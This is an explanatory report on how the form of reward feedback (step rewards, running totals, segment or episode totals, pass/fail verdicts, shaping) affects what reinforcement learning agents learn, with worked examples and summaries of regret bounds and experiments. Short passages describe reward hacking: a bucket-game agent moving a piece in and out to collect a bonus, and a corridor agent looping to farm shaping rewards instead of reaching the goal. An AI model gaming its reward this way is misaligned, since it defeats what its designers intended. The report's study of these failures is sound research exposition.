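# How the form of reward feedback affects what learning agents learn

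## Reward, return and the forms in which reward is reported

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical scores of its behaviour. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot, or a language model that works through a task in many steps. Psychologists study people in much the same position. In each case, someone has to decide how to report the score. A video game shows a running total, an examiner may give one mark at the end or only a pass, and a trainer may add points for partial progress. Learners learn different things from these reports, even when the performance is the same. What they learn depends on how much information about the performance the report contains and on how the learner uses it.

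### An agent and a task with a hidden rule

At each step, an agent receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that scores what it has just done. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run of the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Sometimes later rewards are given less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a formal study of the idea that goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards, lists the episode total, the discounted sum and the average reward as forms this sum can take. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from that point onwards if it keeps to its policy.

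A small game illustrates these terms. The agent has two buckets and a supply of pieces worth different numbers of points. At each of four steps, it can put the current piece in the left or right bucket, or wait. Only one bucket is open at a time, starting with the left, and each successful placement closes that bucket and opens the other. Putting a piece in the open bucket earns its points, putting it in the closed bucket loses a point and returns the piece, and waiting earns nothing. The agent sees the pieces and its own moves but not which bucket is open, and it is not told that the buckets alternate. This is hidden task structure, meaning a rule or state that determines reward and that the learner cannot observe directly.

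The game is a simplified version of one that Pulick, Menkov and colleagues built to compare people with algorithms in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023). In the original, players clear a board of 36 cells by moving pieces into four corner buckets, and a hidden rule determines which moves are legal. Under one rule, the legal bucket alternates between bottom left and top right, changing only after a successful move. The algorithms receive 0 for a legal move and −1 for an illegal one.

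Suppose the agent in the small game waits, puts a two-point piece into the left bucket, tries a three-point piece in the same bucket and is refused, and then puts that piece into the right bucket. Its step rewards are 0, 2, −1 and 3, and its return is 4. If its policy is always to switch buckets after a refusal, the value of its position just after the mistake is 3, the reward still to come.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a reward. It can be harder than it looks, even in this example. The three points at step 4 came from choosing the right bucket, but that bucket was open only because of the success at step 2.

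### Six reports of one episode

The table shows what a learner would receive for this episode under each form of report. The pass mark is a total of 3, and the shaped version adds one point for every piece cleared.

| Form of report | What the learner receives | Can it recover the step rewards from this episode's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after each step | 0, 2, −1, 3 | It already has them |
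| Running total | 0, 2, 1, 4 | Yes, by subtracting the previous total |
| Total per two-step segment | 2, 2 | No |
| Final total | 4 | No |
| Pass or fail | Pass | No |
| Shaped reward | 0, 3, −1, 4 | Yes, if it knows how many points were bonus |

Step rewards and running totals contain the same information. Subtracting each running total from the next gives 0, 2, −1 and 3 again, provided that the learner remembers the previous total. The learner can compute the segment totals from either form, the final total from the segment totals, and the pass or fail from the final total. None of these later conversions can be reversed. An episode with rewards 2, 0, 3, −1 has the same segment totals, 2 and 2, although the agent made its mistake at a different step. An episode with rewards −1, 2, 0, 3 has the same final total but different segment totals, 1 and 3. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) state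 in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that step rewards are enough to calculate an episode's total but cannot in general be recovered from it. A learner that knows its own moves can instead estimate the step rewards statistically by comparing many episodes.

The granularity of feedback is how much behaviour each reported reward covers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) vary it by dividing an episode of H steps into m equal segments and giving one report per segment, so that m = H gives a reward at every step and m = 1 gives one report for the whole episode. Each report is either the sum of the segment's rewards, with some noise, or a thumbs up or down. In their model, a segment with expected sum x gets a thumbs up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A two-step segment with an expected sum of 2 would get one about 88% of the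 time, and a whole episode with an expected sum of 4 about 98% of the time. The verdict is therefore random, whereas a fixed pass mark would always give the same total the same verdict.

Designers choose coarse reward reports mostly because detailed ones are hard to obtain. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs, where it is hard to say what each movement is worth. Efroni and colleagues add that asking for more detail can alter the answers, since a user who has to rate every screen of an interface may lose patience and give lower ratings. But coarse reports make credit assignment harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* that when episodes are long, one signal for the whole episode may contain little information about which parts of the behaviour helped and which did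 damage.

Researchers also call reward dense when it is informative at most steps and sparse when it is zero at almost all of them. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, object that "sparse" usually confuses how often a signal arrives with what it supervises. In the bucket game, for example, a designer could give a tenth of a point for every move of any kind. The agent would then receive a reward at nearly every step but learn nothing from it about which bucket is open.

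Shaping means adding rewards to guide learning towards a goal. The added rewards can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is designed to avoid this by giving each state a score and basing the added reward on the change in score from one state to the next.

### The number optimised and the number observed

Reward can reach a learner in two ways. During training, a learning rule adjusts the weights of a neural network to increase the reward. The agent may also see and act on a number on its screen, in its input or in its instructions, but this number can differ from the reward the learning rule uses.

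In Atari games, a standard test for learning algorithms, the player sees a score, which is a running total. Most researchers run the games with the software described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). This software typically gives the learning rule the change in score between frames as the step reward. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), some agents then keep only the sign of each reward, so that every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1. The episode 0, 2, −1, 3 would become 0, 1, −1, 1. The screen would still show a final score of 4, but an agent trained on the changed rewards would have no reason to prefer a three-point piece to a two-point one.

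When the score is visible, a network can also learn to get the reward from the score instead of from the rest of the game screen. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a study of agents that learn a reward function from human judgements, the experimenters blacked out the score so that the reward could not be inferred from it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the experimenters trained networks to predict reward from game screens that showed the score, and then removed the score. The predictions for Breakout stayed the same, but those for Seaquest became noisy, which suggests that the Seaquest network had been relying on the displayed score. Even so, the noisy predictions were good enough to train a policy that performed about as well as one trained with the score present.

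Some designs use both channels. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) receives its last action and last reward as inputs, while the same reward goes to the algorithm that tunes its weights. After enough training, the network can learn a new task with its weights frozen, because its internal activity now does the learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same arrangement as a fast learner inside a slow one. The slow algorithm tunes the weights over many tasks, and the network's activity stores what the fast learner has found out about the current task. A language model that reads its score in a prompt, but is not being trained, has only the observed channel. The same is true, for practical purposes, of a person in an experiment, because the experimenter chooses the number on the screen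 but has no access to whatever learning rule operates in the person's head.

In this report, saying that a learning rule "optimises" reward describes what the training procedure does and does not imply that the trained agent wants reward. In the forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward works by building habits of computation into a network, and that agents trained in this way will not come to value the reward signal primarily for its own sake. A later forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, records the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This report's use of "optimises" holds whoever is right, so the comparison of reporting forms does not depend on the dispute.

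### What happens when a running total serves as the step reward

A running total and a list of step rewards contain the same information, and a learner that observes the numbers and can subtract can treat them as interchangeable. A learning rule that adds up whatever it receives cannot, because adding up running totals counts each reward again at every later step.

In an episode of three steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the running totals are r₁, r₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂ + r₃. A learning rule that treats these totals as step rewards adds them together and gets 3r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃. In an episode of T steps, the reward from step t appears in the total at that step and at every later one, so the rule counts it T − t + 1 times. The rule therefore maximises the sum of (T − t + 1) × rₜ over all steps, which gives early rewards more weight than late ones.

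This can reverse the ranking of two episodes. Rewards of 3, 0, 0 give running totals of 3, 3, 3 and a score of 9. Rewards of 0, 0, 5 give running totals of 0, 0, 5 and a score of 5. The second episode earned more reward, but the learning rule will push the agent towards the first. Ordinary discounting also favours early rewards, but much less strongly at usual settings. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two episodes are worth 3 and 4.05, so the order stays correct.

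In the bucket game, the mistake at step 3 would arrive as a reward of +1, because the running total at that moment is 1. A learner that looks only at the immediate reward would take the mistake for a success. A learner that compares whole futures would not, provided the episode's length is fixed, because the points already scored add the same amount to every future it compares. It would still give earlier rewards more weight than later ones. If it can also prolong the episode, the points already scored affect its choices too, because each additional step adds the whole positive total again. Treating the running total as the reward does no harm when the only reward comes at the last step of a fixed-length episode, because the total is zero until then.

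*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar error by training a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on tasks that require it to collect evidence from a series of images. A checking program computed a progress score, based mainly on the share of subgoals for which the agent had valid evidence. In one version of the training, the agent was rewarded at each step for the change in this score, so a subgoal counted once. In another, the reward at each step was the score itself, so a subgoal reached at step t and kept until the final step T counted T − t + 1 times. A third version gave no reward for progress and kept only the penalty for errors.

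On 500 test episodes, the model trained on changes in the progress score completed 25.8% of tasks in full, compared with 22.6% for the model trained on the repeated score and 23.8% for the model trained without a progress reward. On 200 separate episodes, the figures were 15.5%, 12.0% and 12.5%. The advantage of changes over the repeated score is reasonably secure on the larger set, where the 95% interval is 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. It is much less clear whether the repeated score is worse than no progress reward, since the gaps are six episodes in 500 and one in 200. The model without a progress reward also verified the largest share of individual subgoals on the larger set. These results come from a single small model and concern a progress score rather than raw reward.

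The remedy is to reward the agent at each step with the change in the running quantity. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) show in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that this works for totals and for any other function of the rewards so far, such as their maximum. The changes add up to the function's final value. If only the best single reward mattered in the bucket game, the agent would receive 0, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 3. The agent may need extra information, in this case the best reward so far, because the right action can depend on it.

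Rewarding the change in a quantity is correct only if its final value is what the designer cares about. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), which studies language models that revise their answers after consulting one another, notes as a drawback that a model which is right and stays right receives no reward. The paper's reward therefore averages the change in answer quality with the quality itself, so a model that keeps a perfect answer gets 0.5 each round. This counts the same quality again in every round, which is sensible if every round's answer matters but an error if only the last one does.

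### Reward earned, structure learned, performance elsewhere

A high return in training does not show whether an agent has learned the hidden structure of its task, or how well it will perform in situations that differ from training (generalisation).

An agent in the bucket game could memorise the moves left, right, left, right and earn the maximum in every training episode. If the game then forced it to wait at step 2, its next move would go into a closed bucket, and in a longer game it would have no memorised move for step 5. An agent that kept track of the open bucket would handle both changes.

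Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measures all three results on the same agents. In one of his tasks, the agent watches a string of ones and zeros, chooses about half of the symbols itself, and earns a reward of 1 if the number of ones at the end is even. The hidden state is whether the count so far is even or odd. Allchin compares the reward earned with the best that any policy could achieve. This comparison matters because random play already achieves 67% of the maximum. He then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the hidden state from the network's internal activity. Finally, he tests the agents on strings of 65 to 128 symbols, after training them on strings of 4 to 32. An agent can also encode the state and still control the task badly.

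*LatentGym* (2026), a testbed for learning across related tasks, includes a transcript in which a language model earned fairly high reward without using the pattern that linked its tasks. The model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the best of five buttons in each of ten successive tasks, and the best button alternated between red and purple. It scored between 0.70 and 0.88 on eight tasks and zero on the other two. It explored all the buttons afresh each time and never referred to earlier winners. Correct answers scored less the more turns they took, so a player who had spotted the pattern could have earned more by answering almost at once. This is one run of one model, but nobody could have told from the eight good scores alone that the model was not using the pattern.

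Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. It becomes possible when the reward is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* warns that optimising a learned proxy can be dangerous because it may, for instance, overlook side effects. Suppose the designer of the bucket game gave a bonus whenever a piece entered a bucket, and let the agent take pieces out again. An agent that repeatedly moved one piece in and out would be hacking the reward. An agent that never discovers the alternation, and simply tries the other bucket after each refusal, would not be, because it earns its points by sorting pieces as the designer intended.

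## Learning from totals over segments and episodes

A learner that receives only the total reward for each episode can often work out what the individual steps were worth. To do this, it needs to know which steps it took, and its episodes must combine those steps in different ways.

### Solving for the step rewards

Suppose a task offers three moves with unknown rewards a, b and c. One episode uses the first and second moves and earns 3. Another uses the second and third and earns 4, and a third uses the first and third and earns 5. This gives three equations:

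- a + b = 3
- b + c = 4
- a + c = 5

Adding the equations a + b = 3, b + c = 4 and a + c = 5 counts every reward twice, so a + b + c = 12/2 = 6. Subtracting each pair's total from 6 gives c = 3, a = 2 and b = 1. The learner now has a reward for each move, although it was only given totals.

Efroni and colleagues turn this into a general method. They assume the agent sees the full state of the task, meaning everything that affects the reward and what happens next, and they treat the reward for each combination of state and action as one unknown. The learner counts how often each combination occurs in an episode. The episode's total reward should equal the sum of each count times its unknown reward, plus some noise.

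Because of the noise, no set of rewards will fit every total exactly. The learner therefore uses least squares, which means choosing the rewards that make the squared gaps between predicted and reported totals as small as possible overall. If it ran the first episode above twice and got totals of 2 and 4, it would in effect work with their average, 3. Writing dₖ for the visit counts of episode k and Vₖ for its total, the estimate is the list of rewards r that minimises

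Σₖ (dₖ · r − Vₖ)² + λ‖r‖²

The last term, a small penalty on large rewards, guarantees a single solution even when there are too few episodes to determine every unknown.

A learner can also use totals without estimating step rewards. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, adjusts the probability of every action in an episode in proportion to the episode's total. Over many episodes, good actions become more likely relative to bad ones because they occur more often in episodes with high totals. Efroni and colleagues point out that when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length.

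### Steps that always occur together

Least squares can't separate the rewards of two moves that always occur together. Suppose the learner's episodes contain either the first two moves, for a total of 3, or all three, for a total of 6. The learner can conclude that c = 3 and a + b = 3. The true values, a = 2 and b = 1, fit the data, but so does any other pair that sums to 3, such as a = 10 and b = −7. More episodes of the same kind only repeat the same equations. With the penalty on large rewards, the learner will estimate about 1.5 for both a and b, but only because the penalty favors an even split.

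This error does no harm in the training task, because every available policy uses both moves or neither, so only their sum affects the return, and the agent has the sum right. But suppose a new task lets the agent make the first move alone or take an alternative that it knows to be worth 1.7. Because it estimates the first move at 1.5, it will take the alternative and give up a move worth 2. The agent could not have detected the error from its training record, because its predictions there were perfect.

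Totals from varied episodes do not always determine the reward of each step. If every episode consists of one opening move and one closing move, adding 1 to the reward of every opening and subtracting 1 from the reward of every closing leaves every total unchanged. The learner can still compare two openings correctly, but it cannot tell what an opening is worth by itself. A report after each step would provide that value.

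### Regret, and the bounds for whole-episode totals

Theorists use regret to measure how much coarse feedback hurts learning. Regret is the return a learner loses while it is still learning. It equals the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner used, summed over all K episodes. If the best policy has an expected return of 4 and the learner's first three policies have expected returns of 1, 3 and 4, the learner's regret after three episodes is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

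When regret grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so the learner needs four times as many episodes to halve it. Efroni and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, in which the learner sees its whole trajectory but only the total reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they obtain:

- SAH√K, when the learner already knows how actions change the state. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest plausible return, and finding that policy is computationally hard.
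- (SA)^(3/2) H√K, again with known transitions, for a practical algorithm. It draws one plausible set of rewards at random in each episode and acts as if they were correct, a technique called Thompson sampling.
- S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, when the learner also has to find out how actions change the state.

All three grow only polynomially with the length of the episode. Du and colleagues later improved the first by a factor of √H, to SA√(HK), by starting with carefully chosen exploratory episodes. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than √(SAHK) in the worst case, even if it receives a reward at every step. So when the transitions are known, seeing only final totals raises worst-case regret by a factor of at most about √(SA).

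These bounds depend on the number of states, so they are useless for a task with too many states to list. Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, assume instead that a known list of d features describes each state and action, and that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. Their learner applies least squares to features instead of visit counts. To explore, it adds random noise to several copies of its reward estimate, plans with each one, and follows the plan with the highest estimated reward. Its regret is of order √(d⁵H⁷K) up to logarithms, which grows quickly with d and H but does not depend on the number of states.

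Most of this work considers the worst case. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for tasks with known transitions that also do better in easier cases. Their regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes if the losses come from a fixed random process, and with the square root of that number if an adversary chooses the losses.

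### More reports per episode

Du and colleagues found that the benefit of more reports per episode depends on what each report contains. With m equal segments per episode, the regret bound for segment sums does not depend on m, apart from logarithms. With a thumbs up or down per segment, the bound contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest possible step reward. This factor falls very quickly as m rises. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds for both kinds of feedback.

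Some arithmetic helps explain the result for sums. Suppose each of 100 steps adds noise with a variance of 1. The noise in a single final total has a variance of 100. If the learner instead receives ten segment sums, each has a variance of 10, and adding them up to judge the whole episode gives a variance of 100 again. Regret depends only on judging whole policies, so the extra reports do little to reduce it. They may still help to identify the rewards of single steps. If a segment boundary falls between two moves that always occur together, the learner can tell their rewards apart, but this improvement does not show up in regret on the training task.

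A thumbs up or down behaves differently because the probability of a thumbs up barely changes between large sums. With one verdict per episode, the chance of a thumbs up is 99.995% for an episode with an expected sum of 10 and 99.988% for one with an expected sum of 9, so a learner would need a huge number of episodes to notice the difference. If each episode is divided into ten segments that share the sum equally, the learner gets ten verdicts per episode. Each segment then has an expected sum of 1 in the first episode and 0.9 in the second, and the chances of a thumbs up are 73.1% and 71.1%.

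Du and colleagues checked both results in small simulated tasks with 100 steps per episode and between 1 and 100 segments. For thumbs up or down, they used 9 states, 5 actions, 30,000 episodes and step rewards between -0.5 and 0.5. Regret rose very steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. With these settings, the exponential factor in the bound is about 3.5 for 20 segments and about 72 billion for one. For sums, they used 3 states and 1,000 episodes because those algorithms are slow to run. As the number of segments grew, regret stayed almost level at first and then fell slightly. The exponential increase in regret arises when sums lie far from zero, where the curve is flat, so it would be much smaller in a task whose episodes all score near zero.

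Liu and colleagues extend both results to tasks described by features. When the feedback is thumbs up or down, they also let the learner decide where to cut each episode into segments. Their regret bound is lowest for equal segments, and choosing the cuts by what happens in the episode changes it only by logarithmic factors. This result is limited as a guide for designers because it concerns an upper bound and assumes a judge whose verdicts always follow the same formula. Human judges may well rate a complete manoeuvre, such as parking a car, more reliably than an arbitrary ten seconds of driving. Du and colleagues give this kind of example as a reason to use segments.

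### When the learner cannot see its own trajectory

All of these methods need the visit counts. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies a learner that doesn't see them. The learner chooses a policy and receives only the episode's total reward, like a programmer who sends a game-playing program to a remote machine and receives only its final score.

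To compare two actions at some late state, this learner can run two policies that differ only there and compare their average totals. But the choice matters only in episodes that reach the state. If 1% of them do, a one-point difference between the actions changes the average total by only a hundredth of a point, and the learner needs about 10,000 times as many episodes to detect it as it would if every episode reached the state. A learner that could see its trajectories would discard the episodes that missed the state and need only about 100 times as many. It could also find out which actions lead to the state and go there on purpose.

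The learner without trajectories has to explore largely at random. If only one of A actions leads onwards at each stage, the chance of reaching a late state shrinks by a factor of A per stage, so regret can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Zhuo and colleagues prove that regret is at least of order A^(H/2)·√K in some tasks, even with only two states per stage. With four actions, A^(H/2) is 1,024 for ten stages and about a million for twenty. Their algorithm has regret of roughly (Ak)^H·√K, where k is the number of states per stage.

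Some tasks avoid this problem because their state can move in only one direction. For example, when a buyer may accept up to k offers from a sequence, the remaining capacity never rises. The factor then becomes roughly (HA)^k, which is polynomial in the number of stages for a small fixed k. In simulations of such a selection problem, the algorithm did about as well as a standard one that was given every state and reward.

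### Outcome and process supervision

Researchers who train language models to reason have a related debate over whether to use outcome supervision, which gives the learner feedback only on the final result, or process supervision, which gives feedback on each intermediate step. Process supervision usually requires somebody to check every step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines an intermediate form, in which the learner gets a verdict on every k-th step. The learner sees the steps in all three cases, so this is the setting of Efroni and colleagues, not that of Zhuo and colleagues.

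Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the episode length H. They study a learner that works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each with its total reward. The learner fits step rewards to half of the data by least squares. It then uses the fit to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and runs any algorithm that requires step rewards on the result.

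The theorem bounds the error in the estimated value of any policy π. With N trajectories and a set ℛ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the error is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number C expresses the assumption about data coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often π takes an action in a state and how often the recorded data contain it.

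Earlier analyses typically required the data to cover whole trajectories, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the actions do not affect the state, and the recorded data come from random choices. A policy that always picks the first action picks it twice as often as it appears in the data, so C = 2. But this policy's exact trajectory appears in only about one in a million recorded episodes. A guarantee based on C therefore needs far less data than one based on whole trajectories.

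The weaker condition is enough, which is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel. The learner might rate early steps 5 points too high and later steps 5 points too low, and still predict every recorded total. The proof uses a state in the middle of the episode that appears often in the data. Once the agent is in that state, what happens next doesn't depend on how it got there, so the data combine many different beginnings with many different endings. If the accumulated error varied between beginnings, it would fail to cancel in some of these combinations, and the predicted totals wouldn't match the recorded ones. The error accumulated by the time the agent reaches a given state must therefore be nearly the same for every beginning. The errors then also cancel for a new policy that passes through the same well-covered states.

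By the same argument, the fitted step rewards can all be wrong, as with the openings and closings above, even though the value of every policy is correct. The theorem's guarantee covers policies in the task that produced the data, but not in a new task that rewards some of the steps separately.

The theorem is also less useful for language models, which prompted the debate. If the state is all the text written so far, the last state contains the whole trajectory, so covering every state means covering every trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their condition loses its advantage in this case. The theorem is more useful where different histories lead to the same state, as they often do in robotics.

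Jia and colleagues also examine the popular method of producing step rewards by restarting the task many times from an intermediate point and recording the outcomes. They prove that an action's advantage, which is the expected return from taking the action minus the expected return from the same state under some reference policy, makes a sound step reward. Using only the expected return from taking the action can lead to a bad policy. For example, suppose the agent's first move commits it to a path with rewards 3, 0, 0 or to one with rewards 0, 0, 2. The expected returns at each step are 3, 0, 0 on the first path and 2, 2, 2 on the second, so adding them up favours the second path, which earns less. The sum counts the late reward repeatedly, which is the reverse of the double counting with running totals. If the reference policy picks each path half the time, the advantages are 0.5, 0, 0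 and −0.5, 0, 0, so adding them up favours the first path.

The equivalence does not hold for every learner that gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tasks in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from step rewards. The paper deals with function approximation, where states are too numerous to treat one by one, so it does not contradict the polynomial bounds of Efroni and colleagues, which grow with the number of states.

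### An argument for a gap of n/ln n

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that process supervision does have a definite advantage. For chains of n reasoning steps, Guo claims that outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many examples, which is 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The two results rest on different assumptions:

| | Jia and colleagues | Guo |
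|---|---|---|
| What the learner produces | A policy | A verifier that judges whether a chain of steps reaches the right answer |
| Data | Trajectories with total or step rewards | Chains with the correct final answer or a verdict on each step |
| Main condition | The data cover the states and actions that candidate policies use | Some reasoners give identical answers but differ in their intermediate steps |
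| Claimed cost of seeing outcomes only | At most polynomial in episode length | About n/ln n times as many examples |

Guo calls the condition in the right-hand column "chain non-redundancy" and claims that the gap exists only when it holds. If all reasoners under consideration took the same steps, verdicts on the steps would add nothing. Guo also notes that the two results are compatible, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n, so it fits within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow.

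The evidence for the exact size of the gap is weak. Guo's theorem gives an upper bound on error under process supervision and a lower bound under outcome supervision, and the proof sketch combines them to get the ratio. But both bounds are proportional to n divided by the number of examples, and they differ only by a logarithm. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, one is about 1.5 times the other, far below the predicted 6.7. Guo also concedes that the bounds are too loose to give meaningful numbers for a real model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the observed ratio was 4.8, and the predicted ratio for the average chain of 14.3 steps was 5.4. That agreement is encouraging, but an n/3 rule would fit just as well.

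Even if the ratio is right, process supervision may cost more. A 20-step chain needs 20 step verdicts but only one final verdict. If all verdicts cost the same, process supervision needs 6.7 times fewer examples but costs 20 times as much per example, so it costs about three times as much overall. It is worthwhile when step verdicts are cheap, examples are scarce, or the designer cares about the steps themselves. Measured results from training language models, which a later section covers, also depend on the training algorithm.

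A third analysis, in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), examines when feedback on outcomes forces a model to keep track of its steps. The model reads a piece of reasoning, writes out its thoughts and predicts whether the outcome is correct. The information its thoughts must carry about the correctness of the steps is at least the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus both the uncertainty that remains after the thoughts and the uncertainty that would remain if all the step verdicts were known. If these three uncertainties are 1 bit, 0.2 bits and 0.1 bits, the thoughts must carry at least 0.7 bits about the steps.

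This bound can fall to zero in two ways even when the predictions are accurate. If a shortcut in the input reveals the outcome, there is little initial uncertainty and the model need not examine the steps. If correct steps often lead to wrong outcomes, or wrong steps to correct ones, the outcome provides little information about the steps. Both conditions depend on the task, not the training method, so a designer can check for them before collecting step verdicts.

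### Redistributing a total over the steps

Visit counts are impractical for an agent that sees images or text, because it may never encounter exactly the same state twice. Several algorithms therefore train a neural network to divide each total among the steps and then train the agent on the resulting step rewards.

An influential early example is *RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019). A recurrent network predicts an episode's final return after each step, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. In the bucket game episode with step rewards 0, 2, −1 and 3, if the prediction starts at 0 and is 6, 6, 4 and 4 after the four steps, the redistributed rewards are 6, 0, −2 and 0, which add up to the true total of 4. The refused placement at step 3 now receives −2, one point for the penalty and one for the wasted turn. The successful placements receive 0 because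 earlier predictions already included their rewards. Redistribution makes credit assignment easier by assigning an action's consequences to the step where they become predictable, rather than by estimating the original step rewards. *RUDDER* brought its largest gains on Atari games with long delays before the reward.

Randomised return decomposition, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2022, again uses least squares. It trains a network to assign each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the episode's total. Adding up every step of a long episode takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm samples a few steps and scales up their sum. This sampling pulls the estimates towards an even split. In the three-move example, sampling a single step each time would give a = 2, b = 1.75 and c = 2.25 instead of 2, 1 and 3, which preserves the order but shrinks the differences. Larger samples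 reduce this distortion but require more computation.

Tang, Cai and colleagues extended the idea to segments, which they call bags, in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (TMLR, 2025). Their transformer network uses both earlier and later steps in the bag to evaluate each step. They found that redistribution gets harder as bags grow longer, and that their method outperformed earlier ones. Du and colleagues note that the evidence is mostly experimental and does not include guarantees about learning speed.

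The problem of steps that always occur together also affects neural networks. A network has to divide the total reward among the steps, and when several divisions fit the data, its design and training determine which one it learns. Good performance on the training task therefore does not prove that the division is correct.

### Inferring a hidden state from trajectory labels

Visit counts also fail when the reward depends on something the learner cannot observe. In the bucket game, suppose every piece is worth 2 points. An agent that tries left and then right earns 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that tries right and then left is refused once and earns −1 + 2 = 1. If the learner records only which buckets it tried, both episodes have the same counts, one left and one right, so the best least squares can do is predict 2.5 for both, however many episodes are in the data.

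*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats this problem as multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to bags of items and the learner has to work out what each item contributed. Each trajectory is a bag, its return is the label, and its steps are the items. A recurrent network processes the steps in order and predicts a reward for each one from the current observation and the network's memory. Training makes the predicted rewards add up to the return. The network can predict a return of 4 for one of the two bucket episodes and 1 for the other only if its memory contains some information about the order of the moves, such as which bucket is open.

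In one of their tasks, an agent has to collect a key before it can earn reward at a treasure, and the observation does not show whether it has the key. The network learned from the totals alone that the treasure's value depends on having collected the key. The experimenters also add the network's memory to the agent's observations, so that the agent can act on the hidden state as well as receive rewards that depend on it. Across their tasks, networks with memory reconstructed the reward functions accurately, and agents trained on the reconstructed rewards performed well. However, the labels came from known reward functions, and human ratings would be less consistent.

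In this design, the reward model finds the hidden state and passes it to the agent. A later section uses probes to examine whether an agent can find the hidden state from reward alone. The reward model is also limited by what its trajectories contain. If the recorded bucket episodes include no waits and no refusals, the model may learn that the open bucket changes at every step instead of after every success. It would predict the totals for those episodes perfectly but fail after a wait, like the agent that memorised its moves.

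## Reward shaping: extra rewards for progress

Every method for learning from totals requires the learner to earn some reward first. If an agent scores only when it reaches a distant goal, and random movement almost never takes it there, nearly all its totals are zero, which leaves nothing to divide among the steps. Shaping addresses this by training the agent on R + F, where R is the original reward for a step and F is an added reward for progress.

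### A corridor with a bonus for approaching the goal

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the field's founding paper, uses a corridor of four states with a goal beyond the fourth. Entering the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move left or right gives −1, and there is no discounting. An agent that starts in the first state and goes straight to the goal earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

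Now suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right between the four states. The straight route earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. But a step to the right and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can keep repeating it. If episodes have no time limit, the agent does best by never entering the goal. If there is a limit, it does best by going back and forth until there is just enough time left to collect the 100 points.

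Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Klassen gives the four corridor states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With γ = 1, a move to the right still earns 3 extra points, but a move to the left now costs 3. If the goal has a potential of 0, entering it pays 100 − 9 = 91, which takes back the bonuses the agent has collected on the way.

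| Route from the first state | Original return | With 3 points per move right | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| Right and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Right and back 100 times, then to the goal | −103 | 206 | −103 |

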